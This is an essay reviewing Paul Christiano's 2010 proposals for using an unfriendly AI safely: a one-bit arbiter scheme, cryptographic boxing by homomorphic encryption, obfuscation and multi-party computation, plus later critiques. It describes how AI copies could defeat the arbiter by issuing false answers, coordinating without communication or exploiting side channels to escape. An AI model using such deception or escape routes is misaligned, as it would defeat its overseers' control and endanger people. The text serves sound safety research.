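Christiano posted *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* on 20 December 2010 to show how much one could get from a hostile AI with only a simple arbiter. He said he did not think boxing was a good idea, but he thought people might be able to build an unfriendly AI before a Friendly one. The post describes a genie in a bottle who wants to destroy civilization, but cares even more about whether its owner sends it home to another world or destroys it. The owner can summon as many genies as he likes. In the AI version, the operator runs a fresh copy for each question, and each copy wants him to press a reward button before he presses a punishment button.

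The method applies to problems whose answers a program can check. Christiano's examples were a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and a physical theory that explains puzzling data. If the arbiter released any valid answer, the AI would choose which one. A valid proof might also contain an encoded threat, and a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI.

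Screening the valid answers for harm is much harder than checking them. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) construct a language model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The construction uses puzzles that they assume nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. They note that a filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to determine. The theorem doesn't apply to a proof checker, because validity is easy to determine, but a proof that passes may still be dangerous to read.

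Christiano's remedy was to keep the answer hidden. Each copy submits an answer to the arbiter, which tells the operator only whether it is valid. Like the box, the arbiter always reports after a fixed time, such as ten minutes. The operator presses the reward button for a yes or the punishment button for a no, then destroys the copy. A copy can get a yes only by submitting a valid answer. It could still get a no by withholding an answer it has found, but it would be punished.

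The operator can reconstruct an answer from a series of these bits. Suppose the valid answers to some problem are 0110, 1011 and 1101, though the operator doesn't know this. He asks one copy for an answer of length 1, the next for an answer of length 2, and so on, until he gets his first yes at length 4. He then asks further copies for a 4-bit answer with a given beginning, trying 0 before 1 at each place.

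| Question | Every copy honest | First copy withholds its answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | begins 0? yes | begins 0? **no (false)** |
| 2 | begins 00? no | begins 1? yes |
| 3 | begins 01? yes | begins 10? yes |
| 4 | begins 010? no | begins 100? no |
| 5 | begins 011? yes | begins 101? yes |
| 6 | is it 0110? yes | is it 1010? no |
| 7 | | is it 1011? yes |
| Result | 0110 | 1011 |

If every copy is honest, the operator gets the shortest answer the copies can find, with ties going to the first in numerical order. Christiano argued that the AI then has "exactly zero influence" over which answer comes out. This does not make the answer safe. In his example, if almost every cure for cancer would also wipe out humanity, the one the operator gets probably would too.

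One false "no" at the first question changes the result to 1011. If the copy asked for an answer beginning with 10 also withholds one, the result is 1101. The copies can therefore deliver any of the three answers, including the most harmful one, if one or two of them accept punishment. The operator can't detect the lie, because a false "no" looks like a true one. A commenter proposed asking for a proof that the answer was the shortest possible. Christiano replied that the AI was supposed to be clever but not omniscient, and that there was probably no such proof short enough for the arbiter to check.

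### The faster method

The prefix search takes up to two questions per binary digit, so a proof a trillion digits long would need up to two trillion questions, plus those needed to find its length. Christiano knew a way to do it with about 80 questions. The operator first finds the length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, which takes about 40 questions because 2⁴⁰ is slightly more than a trillion.

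He then adds random constraints, each satisfied by about half of all possible strings. If there are N valid answers, k constraints leave about N/2ᵏ of them, so about log₂ N constraints leave one or two. Since N can't exceed 2 to the power of a trillion, the right k is between zero and about a trillion, and he can find it with about 40 more questions. The last copy then outputs its whole answer. This is safe only if that copy can find exactly one answer that satisfies all the constraints.

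In the small example, a constraint might require the first and third digits to be equal. Only 1011 of the three valid answers satisfies it, so the random draw picks the answer rather than the AI. But lying is even more effective here than in the prefix search. If a copy is asked for an answer that meets this constraint and falsely reports that none exists, the operator drops the constraint, and the last copy can choose freely among all three answers.

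### Copies that cooperate without communicating

Both methods assume that no copy will sacrifice itself for the others. Yudkowsky objected that the copies could cooperate without contact, because each can predict that the others are in the same situation and will reason in the same way. He appealed to his timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every agent that reasons as it does. The copies don't need to share a goal, as long as cooperating leaves each of them better off. Nesov suggested thinking of all the copies as making a single decision. Another commenter, nshepperd, suggested that the copies might agree to let out only an answer that leads people to build an unboxed AI, which would then serve a compromise among all their goals.

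Christiano, who posted as paulfchristiano, replied that he didn't mind if the copies talked to each other freely, because they had nothing to offer one another. Suppose a copy values reward over punishment by r, values a later escape at w, and thinks its lie will cause that escape with probability q. It gains by lying only if qw exceeds r. A copy that wants its reward button pressed as many times as possible may well lie, since an escaped AI could press it forever. So Christiano required the copy to care most about which button is pressed first. Once the operator has punished such a copy, nothing that happens later matters to it, so w is zero. A goal that depends only on events before a certain date would also work, as would the goal of producing the first paperclip as soon as possible.

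The commenter jimrandomh defended the logic. If each copy cares most about avoiding punishment and only secondarily about destroying the world, then every copy prefers universal honesty to a conspiracy in which it is punished. But he doubted that any real AI would fit this description. It might, for example, expect that taking over the universe would let it undo its punishment in some way the operators hadn't foreseen. Yudkowsky pointed out that the scheme also requires its builders to give an AI a chosen goal that remains stable as the AI modifies itself, which he regarded as a different subject from boxing. Christiano agreed that he hadn't solved that problem, but thought it must be easier to solve for a button than for Friendliness.

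The idea of giving an AI a goal that people can easily satisfy has outlasted the scheme. One commenter, DSimon, suggested a button that satisfies the AI and also shuts it down. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* discusses a similar proposal, in which the AI's primary goal is to be turned off, and when this would be wise.

Christiano withdrew his argument in two stages. In an edit to *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, he admitted that he couldn't prove that a rational copy would be honest. His argument resembled the case for taking both sums in Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a large sum in a sealed container only if it expects the player to leave a small sum on the table. The container is already full or empty when the player chooses, so taking the small sum as well seems to cost nothing. Yet players who leave it end up richer, and Christiano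 thought they were right to do so. If they were, showing that a copy gains by being honest when everything else is fixed doesn't prove that it will be honest. He gave the example of an AI that refuses to press its reward button because it fears that it is only a simulation, and that the real button will be pressed only if the simulated AI refrains.

A later edit says that the scheme "doesn't work at all" and refers readers to comments by Wei Dai and cousin_it. According to cousin_it, an AI that considers a wide enough range of possible worlds outside its box might work out which of them probably contain it, and conspire with other AIs there. Wei Dai's comment, from about 2012, concerns a copy that hasn't begun its search. In the honest run above, the copies asked for answers beginning with 00 and 010 are punished although they have nothing to hide. A copy that doesn't yet know whether it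 will be one of them might commit to a deal among all the copies, and keep to it even after finding an answer that would have earned it a reward. The goals Christiano gave the copies were supposed to leave them nothing to trade, but he had no proof that an agent with such goals would refuse every deal of this kind. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes how its author and Christiano later worked on a variant of Wei Dai's problem and ended with an idea that seemed to work.

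Christiano told Wei Dai that he had learned a lot since writing the follow-up post and that its one-bit scheme did not work, partly because he had never defined the problem precisely enough. He added that the earlier post about boxing had "held up surprisingly well". The security argument in that earlier post, unlike the one for the one-bit scheme, does not depend on the AI's goals.

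## Costs, variants and later assessments, 2011 to 2026

A sound cryptographic box is useless if the AI runs too slowly inside it to finish anything. In *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough* (2009), the security writer Schneier reported Gentry's estimate that a Google search with encrypted keywords would take about a trillion times more computing than an ordinary one. Schneier wrote that computers would need 40 years of steady progress to make up the difference, which assumes that they double in speed every year. He called the extra computing an inherent limitation of the method.

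### How slowly Hal would run

In the comments on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano guessed that one ordinary processor operation would take about 300 homomorphic ones, many of them in parallel. He thought a program using special hardware and the encryption of 2010 might optimistically run "only a couple billion times slower". He would not have been surprised by a 100-fold slowdown if cryptographers designed something for this purpose. His post gave Hal a couple of hours to think, and the table shows how long two hours of ordinary computing would take at various overheads.

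| Overhead | Where the figure comes from | Time for a two-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000,000 | Christiano's guess for 2010 methods | about 460,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | upper estimate from 2024 | about 230 years |
| 1,000 | lower estimate from 2024 | 12 weeks |
| 100 | Christiano's hope in 2010 | 8 days |
| 10 | a level Christiano later thought too high | 20 hours |

One commenter thought memory would add to the slowdown. An ordinary program fetches one item from memory at a time, while an encrypted one must process every item at every step. With 500 megabytes of memory, that alone could slow the program by a factor of 500 million. Christiano agreed that such programs would be very slow, but he expected languages like Lisp, which build programs out of functions, to do much better. If cryptographers found a more compact form of encryption, he thought those programs might run perhaps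 ten times slower on twenty times as many processors.

The same commenter pointed out that a simulated neural network would largely avoid the problem. The computer has to update every neuron anyway, and each neuron needs data only from its known neighbours. The operator would see the network's wiring but not the strengths of its connections, which are encrypted. Christiano's security argument still works if the harmless program that nobody can tell from Hal is a network with the same wiring. This remark remains more relevant than most of the 2010 discussion of computational overhead, because today's language models are neural networks.

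*The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI*, a LessWrong post from August 2024, put the overhead of fully homomorphic encryption at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times. In the post's example, multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers took about nine seconds. An ordinary processor needs roughly a nanosecond, which implies an overhead of about nine billion times, far above the post's range and close to Christiano's guess. The discrepancy arises partly because many schemes pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and process them together, which takes much less time per number than a single multiplication suggests.

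The post also gives a formula for the running time, λ⁴ · 2ᴸ, where λ is the security parameter and L is the depth of the computation, the number of operations that must run in sequence. This formula can't be right. With a typical λ of 128, the first factor alone is about 270 million, and a depth of 100 multiplies it by about 10³⁰. A factor like 2ᴸ does appear in schemes that never refresh their ciphertexts, but the author meant the formula to include bootstrapping, which does refresh them. With bootstrapping, the time each operation takes depends on λ and not on how many operations came before, so a computation with twice as many operations takes about twice as long.

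The overhead is therefore a very large constant factor, which better algorithms or chips could reduce. The author doubted that chips would help much, because encryption multiplies the amount of data by at least a hundred or a thousand. He still thought several breakthroughs might reduce the overhead to a factor of between 1 and 10. That estimate is hard to reconcile with so much extra data, and a later revision of the post raised it to between 10 and 100. He also expected the gap with unencrypted computation to widen, since manufacturers keep improving the chips used to train AI.

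Most of the post concerns training, which Christiano did not have to consider because Hal's design was already finished. A neural network has to run an enormous number of times during training to become capable, so if it might be dangerous before training ends, the operator has to encrypt the training too. An operator who trains the network without encryption and boxes it only afterwards incurs the overhead on a much smaller computation.

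### Paying for the box and holding the key

*The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI* also argues that companies would not use a cryptographic box even if it were much faster, because they build powerful AI to deploy it and a box restricts deployment. At a tenfold overhead, a company would have to use ten times as much computing on safety as on the AI's abilities. This argument is persuasive for a company that wants to box everything it runs, but weaker for a single run on one important problem, where the company could pay ten times the usual price for a few hours.

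The author also worried that a successful box would give great power to whoever holds the key. The keyholder would decide whether anyone could use a superintelligence, and the author thought that misuse might be as dangerous as an AI with bad goals. He suggested splitting the key among several trusted parties, so that decryption requires some minimum number of them to agree. They would also share the computation, using secure multi-party computation (MPC) so that none of them can see the data. He estimated that this would multiply the overhead by another 100 or more.

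Splitting the key takes much less work than splitting the computation, because the parties need to cooperate only when they decrypt the arbiter's verdict or an approved output. The evaluating computer can do everything else as before. Splitting the key protects against one curious or corrupt key holder, but not against a large enough group of them colluding.

### Keys that open only approved outputs

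A commenter on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* later pointed to functional encryption, which comes close to the limited key that Christiano wanted. The owner can issue a key for a particular function f, and anyone who has that key and an encryption of x can learn f(x) but nothing else about x.

For a box, x would be Hal's code and f would be the instruction "run this program for a fixed time, apply the arbiter's test, and give the output if it passes or FAIL if it does not". The owner encrypts Hal, issues the key for f, and destroys the master key that could issue others. Nobody can then read a rejected output. The security argument changes slightly. Suppose Hal would produce an approved answer A, and a harmless program of the same length only prints A. Since f gives the same result for both, an instrument that could distinguish the two runs would break the encryption. Hal therefore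 affects the world only through its choice of A.

Another route is to obfuscate a program that contains the secret key. Alongside their impossibility proof, Barak and colleagues defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires only that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, as x + x and 2x do, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. The impossibility proof does not apply to this goal, because its two programs differ on one input that is very hard to find.

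This weaker promise doesn't obviously hide a key. Cryptographers get around this by using two keys. In a box, the operator would run Hal under both, and the obfuscated program would accept the two outputs only with a proof that they came from the same computation. A program that decrypts the first output and a program that decrypts the second then always give the same answer, so nobody can tell which key is inside. Cryptographers can use this to switch keys partway through a security proof and show that a rejected output stays hidden. The two-key method requires a second encrypted run, plus the proof that accompanies the outputs.

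For years, every proposed construction of indistinguishability obfuscation depended on guesswork or on newly invented assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to build one from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, called this "a pretty amazing theoretical result", though he found the proofs ugly and added caveats. Christiano wanted security against quantum computers, but one of the four assumptions concerns elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer would break it.

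Christiano later commented under *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* that obfuscation was a more natural tool for a box, but was bound to be even slower than homomorphic encryption. His confidence that capable people could devise a restricted key therefore looks justified in theory, but such a key makes the box even slower.

### A quantum box with perfect secrecy

Terrisse (2023), in *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, set out to remove the computational assumption and build a box that would hold against an adversary with unlimited computing power. The model for such secrecy is the one-time pad, which combines each bit of a message with a secret random bit by XOR. Each encrypted bit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message was, so more computing power doesn't help an attacker recover the message.

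Terrisse planned to use a homomorphic scheme by Min Liang that extends the one-time pad to quantum computers. According to Terrisse, the scheme would make programs at most three times slower and needed no unproved assumption, but required a quantum computer. He wanted to write the software in a standard quantum programming language and have another program check the proof of its security. He had been learning quantum computing for about a month, and reported that he could so far compute 15 + 1.

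Terrisse did not think a proof would be enough. He described a Bell Telephone machine that applied the one-time pad and gave off radio signals each time it combined a message with the key. In 1943, by his account, a researcher noticed that an oscilloscope across the laboratory displayed the secret message. The leak came from the machine that held the key, which is also the weak point in Christiano's scheme. Terrisse guessed that even if thousands of cryptographers approved his box, there was about a 95% chance that a superintelligence would find a flaw in it.

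A reader asked why anyone would run an AI whose output nobody could see. Terrisse replied that he did not think running a superintelligence was ever useful. He wanted boxes to become common so that if somebody ran one anyway, it might not destroy the world. He also thought even 256 bits of output would be too many if people examined them closely. His aim is much more modest than Christiano's and avoids the problem of the arbiter, but people who would run a superintelligence recklessly are the least likely to box it.

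Terrisse later found a flaw in Liang's protocol that could let someone extract information about the encrypted program. He wrote to Liang but received no confirmation. He then gave up the quantum plan.

### Splitting Hal among three computers

In July 2026, Terrisse proposed replacing homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation (MPC). Two groups had independently found suitable protocols in the 1980s. The owner splits Hal's code into three shares and sends them to three computers, run by Alice, Bob and Charlie. Each share by itself is random and reveals nothing about Hal, but any two determine the code.

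The method hides a number as the point where a line crosses the vertical axis. To share the number 3, the owner picks a random slope, say also 3, and gives Alice, Bob and Charlie the heights of the line 3 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3. All arithmetic is modulo 7, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 7. Any two heights determine the line and therefore the hidden number, but a single height is consistent with every possible number.

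| Line | Hidden number | Alice | Bob | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3x | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 + x | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Product | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

To add the hidden numbers, each party adds its own two shares without communicating with the others. The results lie on a new line that starts at 5. To multiply the numbers, each party multiplies its two shares, but the results lie on a parabola, which takes three points to determine. If the parties kept multiplying, determining the curve would soon take more points than there are parties.

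They therefore turn the parabola back into a line. Each party contributes a random number, and the parties share the total, r, both on a random parabola and on a random line. If r is 4, adding its parabola to the product's parabola gives one that starts at 6 + 4, which is 3 modulo 7. The parties reveal this parabola and learn the 3, but they can't infer the product from it because nobody knows r. Each party then subtracts its share of r on the line from 3. The new shares lie on a line that starts at 3 − 4, which is 6 modulo 7, the product they wanted.

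Terrisse's program uses a number system with four elements, in which adding and multiplying 0s and 1s gives XOR and AND, so it can run any program. He tested it on the Game of Life, a grid of cells repeatedly updated by simple rules that can in principle carry out any computation. One update of a large pattern took about a second, about three times as long as without protection. In a comment under *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, he described the method as safer and orders of magnitude faster than homomorphic encryption, with no noise or bootstrapping.

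Terrisse's test does not show how fast a real box would run over a network, because a single program simulated all three parties. Terrisse recommended keeping the real computers at least a kilometre apart. A signal takes 3.3 millionths of a second to travel that far, and in that time a 3-gigahertz processor goes through about 10,000 cycles. The parties have to send data for every AND operation, but they can prepare the random numbers in advance and exchange messages for many operations at once, so they wait only once for each layer of ANDs. This suits neural networks, which do many operations side by side, better than programs with long chains of dependent steps.

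### Is three-way secrecy as strong a box?

For any one computer, secret sharing gives a stronger guarantee than homomorphic encryption. Alice's shares have exactly the same random distribution whether the program is Hal or something harmless, so an instrument that responds only to her computer reads 1 with exactly the same probability in both cases, even if the instrument has unlimited computing power. Homomorphic encryption allows a negligible difference between the two probabilities and depends on an unproved assumption.

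A homomorphic box protects against an instrument that reads everything in the evaluating computer, but in Terrisse's box, an instrument that picks up signals from both Alice's and Bob's computers can recover the hidden number by doubling Alice's share and subtracting Bob's. With the shares in the table, twice 6 minus 2 is 10, which is 3 modulo 7. The three computers together contain Hal's whole program, and no theorem limits what they can jointly do to the world.

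An accidental escape by this route seems unlikely. Hal has no access to the random slopes, so it can't control what either computer emits. It can only influence how the two sets of emissions are related, and few things in the environment would respond to that. A person with two radio receivers is a more plausible threat, as are the operators, since any two of them can reconstruct Hal or read a rejected output at any time.

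Terrisse recognised that the computers might leak to one another. He suggested metal cages to block radio waves, signal jammers, underground sites and a single secured wire between each pair, though he noted that researchers have got signals out of such cages before. The wires also need protection because they carry shares, and encrypting the shares in the usual way would bring back a computational assumption. His protocol also assumes that all three parties follow the rules. Adding more parties helps, since it can take a larger group to recover the secret. Two parties alone cannot compute AND with this kind of secrecy.

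MPC therefore relies on physical assumptions in place of a mathematical one, although Christiano had used encryption to avoid physical assumptions. MPC may still be the better choice for someone who considers lattice encryption less reliable than those assumptions, a view that the new attacks of 2026 might support. The two methods can also be combined by running the MPC on homomorphically encrypted data, but this adds the overhead of both.

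### Christiano's later view and cheaper boxes

In 2018 or later, Christiano commented under *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* that the cryptography was fine but that he no longer endorsed the idea or considered it interesting. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in April 2021, he described the post as mostly a side observation from theoretical computer science that he thought might amuse LessWrong readers, and said he was "not proud of it".

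He gave his reasons in a discussion of whether to offer a bounty for better homomorphic encryption. He did not expect side-channel attacks by very sophisticated AI to be an important part of the problem. He expected companies to deploy AI widely, or use it internally, in ways that let it cause plenty of trouble long before an AI under such tight restrictions could transform anything. He thought even a tenfold overhead was "pushing it a whole lot". He preferred ordinary protection against side channels at a tiny fraction of the cost, and caution about what people do with an AI's outputs and how far they let it pursue plans they can't understand.

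He had also lost his earlier hope of an unconditional proof that homomorphic encryption is secure. He now called this "wildly out of reach" because it would be harder than resolving P versus NP, which he hoped was much harder than alignment. Others in the discussion doubted that a bounty would achieve much, since companies already have commercial reasons to improve homomorphic encryption.

A commenter in 2010 had anticipated Christiano's main point, noting that thousands of people already connected their machine-learning projects to the internet without worrying that the projects might take over the world. A cryptographic box offers no protection against an AI that its owners have chosen to connect to the internet. It could matter only if somebody built an AI so dangerous that they were unwilling to run it any other way, and were willing to wait for the answer.

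Later containment proposals mostly accept some physical risk in return for speed. One participant in the bounty discussion suggested one-way data links into shielded rooms, with test computers completely reset after each run. In *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, Schneier (2025) discusses a proposal to run AI under a hypervisor, a layer of software that controls a program's access to the hardware. If the hypervisor fails, physical devices would disconnect the network cables or flood the data centre. Such systems let the AI run at nearly full speed and give people useful answers, but no proof covers every possible leak.

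Vanessa Kosoy's 2018 alignment research agenda, Steven Byrnes's 2022 series on brain-like AI and David Dalrymple's 2023 list of core safety problems all link to Christiano's idea. One commenter on the original post suggested that it might be practical for an AI that is already friendly, has acquired vast resources, and wants to test a more intelligent successor before letting it run freely.
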